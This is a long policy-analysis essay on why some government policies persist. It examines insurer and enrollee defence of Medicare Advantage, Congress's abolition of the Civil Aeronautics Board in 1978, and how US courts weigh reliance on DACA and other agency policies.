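Insurers have money and staff who understand payment rules, but they lack the public sympathy and votes that enrollees have. Most enrollees would never hear about a change in a risk formula unless somebody told them. The Better Medicare Alliance brings the two groups together. It presents itself as a grassroots organisation of enrollees, and the large insurers fund it.

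In *Private Power in Public Programs*, the health policy scholar Andrew Kelly (2023) argues that this account still understates the companies' power because it concentrates on lobbying and campaign money. Insurers can also stop offering plans. When a plan closes, its members must find other coverage and perhaps other doctors, and they are likely to blame the politicians who cut the payments. This threat grows with the number of people a company insures, and it can influence a legislator even if no lobbyist mentions it.

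The evidence in Morgan and Campbell's 2011 book was mixed. They surveyed the same older people repeatedly and found that those in private plans did not become more supportive of market-based reform. People with satisfactory coverage did become less politically active on the issue, which helped keep it off the agenda. At the time, only a quarter of Medicare members were in private plans, and Congress had just cut payments to the insurers. By 2025, more than half were in private plans. In *Consequences of Medicare Advantage for Beneficiaries and Politics*, published that year, Campbell and Morgan judged that the programme had become entrenched and that regulators had been outmatched. They give the most weight to the government's growing dependence on private plans to insure a large and influential group of voters.

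### The limits of 1997

The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 was the first serious attempt to limit payments to private plans. Congress wanted more people in these plans, and allowed several new kinds, but it also wanted to stop paying more for them than for traditional Medicare. The limits were much tighter than intended. Insurers withdrew from many counties, and about two million people lost their plans between 1999 and 2003.

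Congress gave way quickly. Laws passed in 1999 and 2000 raised the minimum monthly payment from $415 to $525 in large urban areas and $475 elsewhere, and offered bonuses to insurers that entered areas without a plan. Kelly estimates that the laws restored around $20 billion. Nancy-Ann DeParle, who ran the Medicare agency at the time, later wrote that the most important reason to save the private plans was that about seven million people were in them. The Medicare Modernization Act of 2003 then raised payments again and gave the programme its present name. The government was soon paying private plans in some counties 124 per cent of the cost of traditional Medicare.

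Over the same years the agency tried to find out what the plans would cost if insurers had to compete on price. It wanted to run trials in a few cities, basing payments on insurers' bids, and chose Baltimore in 1996. Maryland had 978 people in private Medicare plans in 1994 and more than 34,000 by September 1996, so nearly all of this constituency had formed in about two years. The state's insurers warned that older people would pay more for less and would soon be calling their representatives. Maryland's members of Congress objected, and the agency cancelled the trial.

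The agency tried Denver next. The Democratic governor and a Republican senator both opposed the plan, the insurers won a court injunction, and Congress blocked the trial. "We got rolled politically," said Bruce Vladeck, then head of the agency. In the 1997 Act, Congress ordered at least four trials and had an expert committee design them, partly to protect them from this kind of pressure. The committee picked Phoenix and Kansas City. Three large insurers announced they would leave parts of those markets, and the local members of Congress, many of them Republicans whose party favoured competition in Medicare, got the trials stopped before any took place.

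These trials are Kelly's best evidence. Politicians opposed a policy that they or their parties generally supported, and the opposition came from places where voters stood to lose something. Kelly concedes that the effect of a threat to leave is hard to separate from that of ordinary lobbying, and in these cities the insurers were doing both.

### The cuts of 2010

The Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health reform, cut payments to Medicare Advantage by $132 billion to help pay for insuring other people. Medicare's chief actuary forecast in April 2010 that enrolment would fall to 7.4 million by 2017, half of what he would have expected without the law. Enrolment instead rose from 11.3 million in 2010 to 18.7 million in 2017.

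Part of the explanation is that the Obama administration put $8.3 billion back over three years through temporary quality bonuses, even though MedPAC and Congress's own auditors objected. The largest payments came in 2012, an election year. But $8.3 billion is a small part of $132 billion. MedPAC, citing several studies, gives more weight to insurers' decision to lower their bids, which protected the rebates and therefore the benefits that attract members.

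The insurers had usually warned that payment cuts would hurt older people. Cuts did so after 1997, but much less after 2010, because the later cuts came in gradually and the insurers by then earned too much of their profit from the programme to leave easily. Campbell and Morgan note that this dependence has given officials some leverage. The programme's growth has therefore strengthened the government's position in this respect, though it has weakened it in others.

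### The disputes since 2023

Each winter the Medicare agency proposes payment rates for the following year, and in spring it announces the final rates, which are usually higher. In 2023 it proposed an increase of 1 per cent. Insurers paid for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign, including a commercial in which pensioners at a bowling alley complained about cuts, and 61 senators from both parties signed a letter supporting the programme. The final increase was 3.3 per cent. For 2026 the agency proposed 2.2 per cent and, in April 2025, announced a final increase of 5.1 per cent. It attributed most of the 2026 revision to newer data showing that costs in traditional Medicare were rising faster than it had assumed, so lobbying does not explain all of these changes.

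The government has also won some of these disputes. It held the 2025 rates at the level it had first proposed, despite the insurers' protests. It changed the formula for risk scores so that insurers gain less by recording extra diagnoses. After the 2023 campaign, it agreed to phase in the new formula over three years, but it finished on schedule in 2026, and MedPAC reports that the change is working as intended. Even so, average rebates reached a record high in 2026 because insurers again adjusted their bids.

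In February 2026 AHIP (2026), the insurers' main lobbying group, warned that the rates proposed for 2027 lagged behind medical costs and could lead to more lost coverage and smaller benefits. In April CMS dropped almost a dozen measures from its quality ratings and returned to an older, more generous bonus system, which will give insurers more than $18 billion over ten years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *CMS finalizes Medicare Advantage star ratings overhaul*). MedPAC has recommended since 2020 that Congress replace these bonuses, because they are expensive (about $16 billion in 2026) and give patients little information about quality. In October Centene joined several other companies that have sued to have the scores behind their bonuses recalculated (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Centene sues the CMS over 2027 Medicare Advantage star ratings*).

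The largest insurers are themselves reducing benefits. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Insurers say their 2027 Medicare Advantage offerings preserve benefits*, describes an analysis showing smaller dental allowances and premium refunds for 2027, as the companies try to restore their profit margins. This could become self-undermining feedback if members start to leave, but so far they have not. According to Arnold Ventures' *Medicare Advantage in 2026* (2026), insurers had expected enrolment to fall in 2026, but it rose by 1.1 million. The latest count, which MedPAC (2026) published in July, is 35.5 million people, or 55 per cent of those eligible. HME News' *Growth in Medicare Advantage enrollment slows down* reports that growth has slowed to 3 per cent a year, from an average of 9 per cent between 2007 and 2024. The official projection for 2027 is about 34 million, which would be a fall, but such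 forecasts have a poor record.

### How much the government overpays

MedPAC estimates that the government will spend 14 per cent more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. The difference is $76 billion, out of total payments of $615 billion.

The largest part, $57 billion, comes from what MedPAC calls favourable selection. People who choose private plans tend to need less care than others with the same risk score, so the formula pays too much for them. Another $22 billion comes from coding. Insurers record more diagnoses for their members than doctors in traditional Medicare record for similar patients, which raises the risk scores. Without these two effects, private plans would have cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.

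The insurers reject the estimate. Better Medicare Alliance (2026) objects that it compares two very different models of care and leaves out what members and taxpayers gain from the private model. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the $76 billion as pure waste, since much of it pays for dental care and lower charges that people value. But MedPAC was estimating what the government would otherwise have spent on these people, and the value of the extra benefits does not change that amount.

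The more serious objection concerns the coding estimate. *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service*, in Becker's Payer Issues, notes that leaders of the Medicare agency published different figures on coding early in 2026. MedPAC's own estimate of the total excess also fell from 20 per cent for 2025 to 14 per cent for 2026, partly because of the new risk formula and partly because of new data. Yet even if the whole $22 billion for coding were wrong, the excess would still be $54 billion, or about 10 per cent. To disprove the excess entirely, the insurers would also have to show that favourable selection is mostly an illusion, and MedPAC says that a growing body of research supports its selection figures.

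### Whether people simply prefer it

Perhaps the programme lasts because its members like it. Joining is voluntary, and enrolment grows every year. Private plans cap what a patient can pay in a year, and for most people they cost less than traditional Medicare with a comprehensive supplement. Among people whose incomes are low enough that they also qualify for Medicaid, 62 per cent of those in private plans said their coverage had met their expectations, compared with 45 per cent of those in traditional Medicare.

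Among all members, though, the figure was 65 per cent in both. If private plans were plainly better, we would expect a gap, particularly since their members receive $2,660 a year in rebates. Many people also made no active choice. In one survey, 69 per cent of Medicare members had not compared their options during the previous enrolment period. Nearly six million people are in group plans arranged through an employer or a union.

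Some members may in practice be unable to leave. People can buy Medigap on equal terms for six months after they join traditional Medicare. After that, in most states, insurers can refuse them or charge them more because of an existing illness, unless they tried a private plan and left within a year. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, 74 per cent of Medicare Advantage members in 2023 had the kind of condition that Medigap application forms ask about. They could return to traditional Medicare, but perhaps without Medigap to protect them from its unlimited charges. This switching cost tends to rise as people get older and sicker.

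But it probably does not explain most of the enrolment. Four states (Connecticut, Maine, Massachusetts and New York) require insurers to sell Medigap to older applicants whatever their health, so people there can return to traditional Medicare with less risk. More than half of Medicare members in New York and Connecticut have still chosen private plans, though fewer than 40 per cent have in Massachusetts. A better test would compare how often seriously ill members leave private plans in these states and in similar states without the guarantee. If they left much more often where the guarantee exists, that would mean many of those who stay in private plans elsewhere are trapped.

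Members' preference for private plans could explain why the plans survive, but not why the government pays 14 per cent more for them. Members would presumably still like their plans if taxpayers paid less, provided the benefits stayed the same. By MedPAC's figures, though, the benefits depend heavily on the extra money. Rebates make up 15 per cent of all payments, or about $92 billion, which is not much more than the $76 billion excess. Members may therefore value the subsidy more than private insurance itself. Policy feedback also fits the political evidence better than preference does, since legislators in Maryland and Kansas City resisted even a local experiment with lower payments.

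The two explanations differ on what would happen if traditional Medicare offered the same extras. Most people would stay in their private plans if they value private management of their care, but many would leave if they value the dental allowance and the cap on charges. Congress came close to a partial test of this in 2021, when Democrats proposed adding dental and vision coverage to traditional Medicare. Kelly reports that the insurers opposed the proposal, partly for fear that their own plans would look less attractive. Congress did not add the benefits.

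## The US airline regulator that Congress abolished

Medicare Advantage lasts partly because companies and their customers both defend it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares, also had strong defenders in most of the airlines and their unions. By the 1970s it was almost forty years old. Congress voted to end it in 1978, although Pierson's theory suggests that such an old and well-defended arrangement should be very hard to end.

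Congress had created the Board in 1938. The airlines were the main lobbyists for it, according to *Deregulating the Airlines*, a book review from the Cato Institute. The Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. It also controlled mergers and agreements between airlines, as Smith and Cox explain in *Airline Deregulation*. The sixteen airlines already flying in 1938 kept their routes, and over the next four decades the Board refused nearly a hundred applications for new service. Robson, who chaired the Board from 1975 to 1977, recalled in *Airline Deregulation* that it once took eight years to let Continental, an established airline, fly between San Diego and Denver.

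*The Politics of Deregulation* (Derthick and Quirk, 1985) is the standard account of how airline regulation ended. Political scientists had believed that an "iron triangle" of the agency, the industry and the members of Congress who oversaw them protected such regulation. In their view, all three gained from keeping competition out, so it hardly mattered that nearly all economists thought the regulation inefficient.

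### What California showed

The economist Lucile Keyes criticised the limits on new airlines as early as 1949, with little effect. The Board had no power over flights within a single state, which allowed the law professor Michael Levine to make an easy-to-understand comparison in 1965. He showed that fares within California were about half those on interstate routes of similar length. Another researcher reported a similar result in 1970, according to a Hoover Institution account.

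Pierson argued that political mistakes last because people can rarely see how an alternative would perform. In California they could see one, because airlines there flew the same kinds of aircraft without regulation by the Board. The state's mild weather and busy routes may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

High fares did not make the airlines rich. In 1974 the economists George Douglas and James Miller found that airlines could not compete on price, so they competed by flying more often, which left their planes emptier. Suppose a flight costs $6,000 to operate. At a fare of $100 it needs 60 passengers to break even, and at $120 it needs only 50. If the regulator sets the fare at $120, airlines keep adding flights to attract each other's customers until the average plane carries about 50 people. Passengers pay a fifth more, and the airlines make no extra profit.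 Airline workers did better, because their unions won some of the extra revenue as higher wages.

### The hearings and the Board's own staff

In 1974 Senator Edward Kennedy hired Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, to run the staff of a minor subcommittee. Breyer offered him a choice of two subjects, airline regulation or procedural reforms suggested by Watergate, and Kennedy chose airlines. At the hearings in 1975, only the industry and the Board defended the existing system. The acting transportation secretary testified for deregulation that February, as he later described in an article for FindLaw, and the Ford administration was already working on its own proposal.

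Passengers had always noticed high fares, but few blamed a government board for them. Kennedy linked the two in his opening statement, which the Transportation Research Board quotes: "The cost of this regulation is always passed on to the consumer." Airlines and other long-standing members of the industry warned of lower safety, more mergers, harm to workers and the loss of flights to small towns. Senator Howard Cannon, whose subcommittee, unlike Kennedy's, was responsible for aviation, then held his own hearings. He was neutral at first but gradually came to support deregulation.

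Derthick and Quirk emphasise that the idea of deregulation was already available when politicians needed a response to high inflation. Officeholders who want to respond quickly to an urgent problem have to choose from existing proposals.

Some of the Board's staff had also lost faith in its work. J. Michael Roach, a lawyer there, was told only the name of the airline that would get a route and had to write the official reasons for the choice. He made them up, and the Board did not change a word. In July 1975 a study group of Board staff, with Keyes as an outside member, recommended ending the limits on routes and fares within three to five years.

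President Jimmy Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn chairman of the Board in 1977. What Kahn saw there persuaded him to move toward deregulation, though he had not arrived determined to do so. Under him the Board allowed deep discounts and let more airlines compete on the same routes. Passenger numbers and airline profits both rose in 1978, which made predictions of ruin harder to believe. Kahn's changes also left the airlines with less to defend, because blocking the bill in Congress would not have stopped the Board from letting in competitors.

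### How the airlines split

United, the largest airline, had received almost no new routes for eight years, and in 1974 it began to push for reform. The airlines' trade association took positions only when all its members agreed, so United's decision kept the association from taking a side, according to a history quoted by Econlib (2018). The pilots' union had much to lose but employed no full-time lobbyist. The economist Gary McDonnell has suggested that the unions may have expected the airlines to lobby for them.

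The Airline Deregulation Act became law in October 1978. It phased out the Board's power over routes by the end of 1981 and over fares a year later, and it closed the Board on 31 December 1984. To reassure small towns, Congress promised them subsidised flights for ten years. It was still paying for them decades later, so this temporary compensation proved harder to end than the Board.

Scholars disagree about whether ideas or interests did more to end the Board. Levine's *Revisionism Revised* argues that theories based on interest groups could not explain why Congress would dismantle a scheme that still benefited some of those groups. Bad regulation may sometimes simply be a mistake, which a government can correct. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* disputes Derthick and Quirk's emphasis on ideas and argues that a sound economic theory of regulation should also explain deregulation.

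The airline case alone cannot settle this, because the evidence against regulation was strong and the defenders of regulation were divided. Trucking, another of Derthick and Quirk's cases, is more informative. Truckers and their union were united, and they profited more from regulation than the airlines did, yet Congress deregulated trucking in 1980. Interests probably explain why the airlines resisted weakly, but not why Congress also overcame stronger opposition two years later.

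### When policies undermine themselves

R. Kent Weaver has given the most developed account of self-undermining feedback. In *Paths and Forks or Chutes and Ladders* (2010), a comparison of public pension systems, he argues that a government is likely to replace a policy when the effects that weaken it outweigh those that strengthen it, small repairs are no longer available, and an affordable and politically attractive alternative exists.

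In the early 1970s the Board had tried to repair the system by stopping most new route awards and letting airlines agree to cut flights so that their planes would be fuller. This protected profits at passengers' expense and gave Kennedy's witnesses more to criticise. Deregulation was also cheap to carry out, because it required nothing like the double payment in pension reform and airlines could keep using the same planes and crews.

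Weaver and Alan Jacobs later described several ways in which a policy can undermine itself. An organised group may accept a policy for its early benefits, then turn against it when unexpected losses appear. United, for example, had prospered under regulation but rebelled when the Board stopped giving it routes. Politicians may draw voters' attention to losses, which people tend to feel more strongly than gains. Dissatisfaction may also lead people to develop new alternatives.

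*Unraveling from Within* (Oberlander and Weaver 2015) lists conditions that strengthen these effects. The Board met most of them, with one important exception.

| Condition | Airline regulation in the 1970s |
|---|---|
| Prominent politicians can gain votes by attacking the policy | Yes. Kennedy was considering a run for president |
| Those who benefit are unorganised | No. Airlines and unions were organised, though divided |
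| The policy imposes concentrated losses on some groups | Partly. United lost heavily, but passengers' losses were widely spread |
| People outside the agency have expertise | Yes. Academics had studied the alternatives for decades |
| Small repairs have failed to solve the problem | Yes. Limits on routes and flights had not satisfied critics |
| The agency's task is inherently difficult | Yes. Staff had no clear basis for choosing between airlines |

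Their list also includes costs that emerge soon after a policy begins. These help the policy's original opponents, who have not yet adapted and still have reason to fight, whereas late costs can turn its supporters against it.

Oberlander and Weaver warn that self-undermining feedback is rarely enough to change a policy. The groups a policy harms may have to wait for sympathetic politicians, and in a system with many opportunities to block legislation the problem may continue. Regulation itself produced the half-empty planes, United's grievance and the disillusioned staff, but the Board's critics were also helped by the inflation of the 1970s and California's exemption, which regulation did not cause.

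### Why the airlines did not go back

The airlines did not win back their protection once public interest faded, even though passengers are no better organised than the taxpayers who pay for Medicare Advantage. Patashnik and Zelizer explain in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) that reforms with widely spread benefits last when they change the institutions in which the next dispute will take place, or when they give companies something to protect. The public seldom keeps such reforms in place by defending them.

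Airline deregulation did both. With the Board closed, an airline that wanted protection from competition had no agency to ask for it. By contrast, when Congress removed many tax loopholes in 1986, it left its procedures for writing tax law unchanged, and lobbyists used them to obtain new loopholes. Patashnik also compared airline deregulation with the procurement reforms of the 1990s, which simplified government purchasing. Kelman (2008) reports in *How to sustain reforms* that Patashnik thought these reforms were less secure because the old interest groups had survived, and that he regretted that the reforms had not put the lawyers who challenged government contracts out of business.

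The airlines, meanwhile, rebuilt their businesses around the freedom to choose their own routes. Many adopted hub-and-spoke networks, in which passengers from many cities change planes at one central airport. The first city an airline connects to its hub adds one pair of cities it can sell tickets between, while the twentieth adds twenty pairs, because its passengers can reach the hub and the nineteen cities already connected. With all twenty connected, the airline serves 210 pairs. Each new connection makes the next one more valuable, which is increasing returns in Pierson's sense. No airline could freely plan such a network under the Board, which had awarded routes one at a time, often after years of argument.

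Patashnik considers investments like these a main reason the reform lasted. Companies that had spent heavily on hubs would lose money if the government began assigning routes again. Southwest, which had flown only within Texas, expanded across the country with a low-cost model that would have made little sense if the Board still set fares. Among the older airlines, Braniff went bankrupt in 1982 and Eastern and Pan Am closed in 1991, so some of the companies with the most reason to want regulation back could no longer push for it. Their failures suggest that the airlines had been right to fear competition, even though regulation had not made them especially profitable.

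Deregulation still has critics. Sitaraman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the industry would never meet the country's needs without new rules to protect competition and passengers. He has also argued that deregulation concentrated flights at large hubs and left smaller towns with worse service. The Reason Foundation's *Re-regulating airlines won't help air travelers* disputes this. Stout acknowledged in testimony to the House in 2026 that control of hubs helps established airlines against newcomers, but he blamed government for the biggest limits on competition and asked Congress to remove restrictions before adding any. Borenstein and Rose, in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They*, describe the transition as long and uneven but see little reason to regret deregulation.

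If Stout is right about the hubs, the investments that protected deregulation have also weakened the competition it was meant to create. A government that wanted to restore that competition would now face opposition from airlines that have grown large without the Board.

### What studies of lasting policies miss

The Board's abolition is a reason to be cautious about the evidence for policy feedback. Much of that evidence comes from programmes such as Social Security, which researchers study because they have lasted. Campbell has also criticised researchers for tending to choose cases in which feedback had already appeared. Geddes's *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* describes the same habit in comparative politics, where scholars who wanted to explain revolutions examined only countries where one had occurred.

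A researcher who studies only surviving policies might find that most have organised beneficiaries and conclude that organisation protects them. The study would leave out the Board, which had organised beneficiaries but was abolished. Studying only survivors also makes policies in general look more durable than they are. It is just as easy to make the opposite error by generalising from the Board, which is famous because Congress abolished it, so its case can't show how often abolition happens.

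Complete lists of programmes give a better idea of what usually happens. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman found that when the US government closes an agency, it usually moves the agency's work elsewhere. The Transportation Department took over some of the Board's duties, including the small-town subsidies, but no agency took over regulating domestic fares and routes. Patashnik and Zelizer cite later research on federal spending programmes, which found that a programme has about a 1 per cent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, so about one in ten ends within a decade. The risk then slowly declines.

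Increasing returns would make programmes less likely to end as they age, but the average risk can also fall because weak programmes end first. Suppose a government starts 100 programmes. Fifty are weak and each has a 10 per cent chance of ending every year, while the other 50 are so strong that they never end. In the first year, five of the 100 end, or 5 per cent. After ten years, about 17 weak programmes and all 50 strong ones remain, and about 2.6 per cent of them end in the next year. The risk has roughly halved, although no programme has become harder to end. To show that time entrenches a policy, researchers have to follow the same policy and see whether it becomes harder to end.

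Comparing proposals that barely passed with ones that barely failed avoids much of the selection problem, because the two groups began with almost equal support. *How long do policy changes matter* makes this comparison for American referendums and finds that proposals that barely passed tend to stay in force, while those that barely failed tend to remain unenacted. Policies therefore do persist, even when researchers have not chosen them for having lasted. But the study attributes this mainly to declining public attention after the vote, which can happen even if nobody has invested in the result. Inattention may have protected the Board as well. Few voters had thought about it before Kennedy's hearings, and Congress voted to abolish it three years later.

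## DACA and how courts treat reliance on a policy

Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board by passing a law, and no court asked whether it had thought enough about the airlines that had planned around regulation. A US agency has less freedom to end one of its own policies, because people who lose by the change can usually sue and make the agency defend its reasons. The leading ruling on what the agency owes them concerns Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which protects from deportation some immigrants who came to the country as children and have no legal status. The government ran DACA itself rather than delegating it to an outside body. Still, hundreds of thousands of people planned their lives around it, even though the government had said from the start that it could end their protection at any time.

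### The policy and its rescission

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created DACA in June 2012 with a three-page memorandum. It did not seek public comment through rulemaking, as Wolfman (2021) notes in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*. Successful applicants received a renewable two-year decision not to deport them, which lawyers call forbearance. Other rules made them eligible for work permits and for federal benefits such as Social Security. About 700,000 people obtained DACA. Only people who were in the United States on 15 June 2012 could qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA)*.

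In 2014 DHS announced a similar programme for parents, which would have covered 4.3 million people. Texas and 25 other states won a court order blocking it before it started. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that DHS had no authority to make so large a group eligible for work permits and benefits, and an evenly divided Supreme Court left that ruling in place. When the Trump administration cancelled the programme in June 2017, nobody had received anything from it, so no one stood to lose a job or a home.

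DACA was five years old by then. That September the attorney general, Jeff Sessions, advised that it had the same legal defect, and the next day Elaine Duke, the acting head of DHS, ended it. People whose status expired within six months could renew once more, and everyone else would lose protection when their current term ran out. The University of California, several states, the civil rights organisation NAACP and some DACA recipients sued. Judges in California and New York ordered DHS to keep accepting renewals while the cases continued. A third judge, in Washington, gave the department 90 days to issue a better-explained decision. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, could have made a new decision, but she defended Duke's and added her own reasons.

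### The ruling of 2020

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), or *Regents*, five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to set the rescission aside. Everyone agreed that DHS had the power to end DACA, but they disputed how it had done so. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must reject agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means those the agency has not reasonably considered and explained. Chief Justice John Roberts considered only Duke's reasons from 2017, because Nielsen had not made a new decision, and found two failures.

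Sessions had relied on a ruling about work permits and benefits. Duke could have withdrawn the permits and benefits and still declined to deport people, but nothing in her memorandum showed that she had considered this. The Court had faulted a car-safety agency for a similar mistake in 1983. The agency had dropped a rule because it decided that automatic seatbelts would not work, even though manufacturers could also have met the rule by fitting airbags.

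Duke had also ignored reliance on DACA. The U.S. Supreme Court (2020) repeated the plaintiffs' account of what she should have considered. Recipients had enrolled in degree courses, started careers and businesses, bought homes and married. They had 200,000 children who were US citizens. Employers had trained recipients, and a group of 143 businesses estimated that hiring and training replacements would cost $6.3 billion. The plaintiffs also predicted losses over ten years of $215 billion in economic activity and $60 billion in federal tax, as well as losses of up to $1.25 billion a year in state and local tax.

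Not all of these losses come from reliance. A hospital that trained a nurse because it expected her to stay has a reliance interest, and the $6.3 billion is a switching cost. A state that collects less tax has lost a benefit, whether or not it had planned around the money. The Court did not need to separate reliance from lost benefits, because Duke had considered neither.

The government argued that nobody could have a legal reliance interest in a two-year grant that conferred no rights. Roberts accepted that these terms might weaken the recipients' claim, but held that DHS had to judge that itself before a court reviewed it. DHS could still conclude that the reliance was unjustified or that other concerns outweighed it. It could also have let people finish a degree, a period of military service or a course of medical treatment before their protection ended. Roberts did not require DHS to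 make such allowances, only to find out whether people had relied on the policy, decide how serious their reliance was, and weigh it against the reasons for ending DACA.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two others, thought reliance was irrelevant because Congress had never given DHS the authority to create DACA, and no amount of reliance could justify continuing to use a power it lacked. He pointed out that the department had always described grants of this kind as revocable, including in court when it defended them. He also found it perverse that DHS needed detailed reasons to end a programme it had created without them. He predicted that agencies would be less willing to grant this kind of relief if undoing it took years of litigation. The majority never answered his main point. *(Chief Justice) Roberts’ Rules of Reliance* (Fishman, 2023), a critical account from a group that favours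 lower immigration, notes that the Court chose not to decide whether DACA was lawful.

Justice Samuel Alito complained that judges had stopped a president from ending DACA for an entire term without ever holding that he could not. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought that Nielsen's memorandum, which did discuss reliance, was good enough, and he expected the ruling to cause only some delay. The delay mattered because Trump lost the election less than five months later. But the judges were not solely responsible for it, since DHS could have made a new decision in 2018 and declined to. If Nielsen had made one, the justices would have had to consider her reasons.

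### DACA since the ruling

In July 2020 DHS stopped accepting new applicants and shortened renewals to one year while it reconsidered the policy. A judge in New York found that Chad Wolf, the acting secretary who had ordered these changes, held the post unlawfully, and DHS restored the full programme in December. In 2022 the Biden administration replaced the original memorandum with a regulation, this time after public comment.

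By then the main threat came from Texas, which had sued in 2018 to end DACA. Judge Andrew Hanen ruled the original policy unlawful in July 2021 and the new regulation unlawful in September 2023. Even so, he let people who had first obtained DACA before 16 July 2021 keep it, according to USCIS's *Important Update on Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals*. He reasoned that it would be unfair to suddenly end a programme that so many people had come to rely on. Thomas had argued that reliance should count for nothing when a programme is illegal. Hanen agreed that DACA was illegal but still gave reliance considerable weight. His cut-off date worked much like the one for settled status after Brexit.

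In January 2025 the Fifth Circuit agreed that the regulation broke immigration law. According to CBS News, the court limited its ruling's effect to Texas and paused it for existing recipients, and Hanen then had to set the terms. The government proposed to accept new applicants again, but to give those in Texas protection from deportation without a work permit. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that a current recipient who moved to Texas could lose their permit. According to Forum Together's *Current Status of DACA* (2026), the case was still pending in July 2026 and recipients nationwide could still renew.

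Renewal has become much slower, however. Solis (2026) found in *DACA recipients are losing their protected status due to lengthy administrative delays* that approvals took about two weeks in 2025 and three months by July 2026. CBS News' *DACA renewal applications face record delays, costing some their jobs* later put the median wait at seven months. The government attributes the wait to enhanced screening. DACA expires on a fixed date, so a person whose renewal is late cannot legally work until it is approved. DHS also maintains that DACA confers no legal status. Immigration officers arrested 261 recipients over ten months of 2025, according to a document cited by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Detentions of DACA recipients show they're not shielded from Trump's mass deportations* (2025).

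Whatever their cause, the delays have some of the effects the 2017 rescission would have had. They are probably also harder to challenge. Recipients can sue over unreasonable delay, but there is no single memorandum whose reasons a court could examine.

About 500,000 people still have DACA, 80,000 of them in Texas, according to *Texas DACA recipients fearful as protected status expires* (Santos Cid, 2026). The total is more than a quarter lower than in 2020, so the group that could defend the policy has shrunk, but many of those who remain have more to lose. Itzayana Mondragón, whom Santos Cid interviewed, applied in 2016 as a teenager. She has since become a nurse, bought a small farm with her husband and had two children, so ending the policy would hurt her far more now than it would have in 2016.

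### How the rule on reliance developed

Roberts took the duty to consider reliance from two earlier cases. One, *FCC v. Fox* (2009), arose when the broadcasting regulator began to treat isolated swear words on television as indecent after years of tolerating them. The Court upheld the change, holding that an agency must show that it knows it is changing policy and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must explain itself more fully if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact or if people have "serious reliance interests" in the old policy.

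The Department of Labor failed this test in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016). Since 1978 it had accepted that car dealers need not pay overtime to service advisers, the employees who sell repairs to customers. In 2011 it reversed its position with almost no explanation. Dealers and advisers had negotiated pay under the old policy, and dealers now risked claims for back pay. The Court refused to defer to the new regulation and sent the case back to a lower court.

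In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) organized these requirements into two steps. A court first asks whether the agency changed an existing policy. If it did, the court asks whether the agency showed it was aware of the change, gave good reasons for it and took account of serious reliance on the old policy. An agency that has done all this may make the change, even if people lose a great deal.

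The case began when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to let two companies sell e-cigarette liquids in dessert and fruit flavours. The companies said the FDA had told applicants it would accept many kinds of evidence, then demanded expensive long-term or randomised studies. The justices unanimously found no change of policy on this point, because the FDA's guidance had been too noncommittal to contradict. The FDA had also said marketing plans were critical, but it did not read the companies' plans "for the sake of efficiency". It did not dispute that this was an error, so the Court told the lower court to reconsider only whether the error had made any difference.

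Vague guidance therefore protects people less than clear guidance, even if they spend just as much preparing to comply with it. An agency that may want to change its policy later thus has a reason to stay vague.

The decision also leaves some doubt about how far *Regents* extends. The Court did not decide whether an agency must meet these requirements when it departs from nonbinding guidance. It treated the DACA memorandum as a special case because DHS had used it to create a standard process for deciding individual applications. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025), highlights Alito's statement that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest. DACA recipients could reply that they had more than a belief, because DHS had approved each of them individually.

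Courts can't require an agency to consider reliance if Congress has barred them from reviewing the decision. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that Congress had barred review of the government's decision to end temporary protected status for Haitians and Syrians, according to Law360's *Justices Let Trump End Temporary Status For Haiti, Syria*. This status lets people stay in the United States while war or disaster makes their own country unsafe. Some Haitians had held it since the 2010 earthquake, so they had relied on it for longer than anyone has relied on DACA.

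### When reliance earns more than an explanation

Some savings banks received money in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). In the 1980s American regulators could not afford to pay off the depositors of every failing savings bank, so they persuaded healthier ones to take them over. Glendale Federal took over a Florida bank whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. Regulators agreed that Glendale could count this gap as an asset, called goodwill, when calculating whether it had enough capital. In 1989 Congress outlawed the practice. Glendale had to raise new capital from private investors, and regulators seized the other two banks in the case.

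The Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. In the main opinion, Justice David Souter read the contracts as a promise to cover the banks' losses if the rules changed, not to keep the rules the same, so Congress was still free to change the law.

The banks had bargained for this promise and taken on large debts in return, whereas DHS had told DACA recipients in writing that they had no rights. A recipient facing deportation may have had more to lose than any shareholder in Glendale. But the remedy depends mainly on what the government promised and much less on how badly the change hurts people.

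English courts can go further under a doctrine called legitimate expectation. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had moved Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, and a few other patients into a new home and promised they could live there for as long as they chose. Five years later it decided to close the home because it was too expensive. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise because the promise was clear, only a few people had received it, and keeping it would cost the authority only money. American courts almost never hold an agency to an informal promise.

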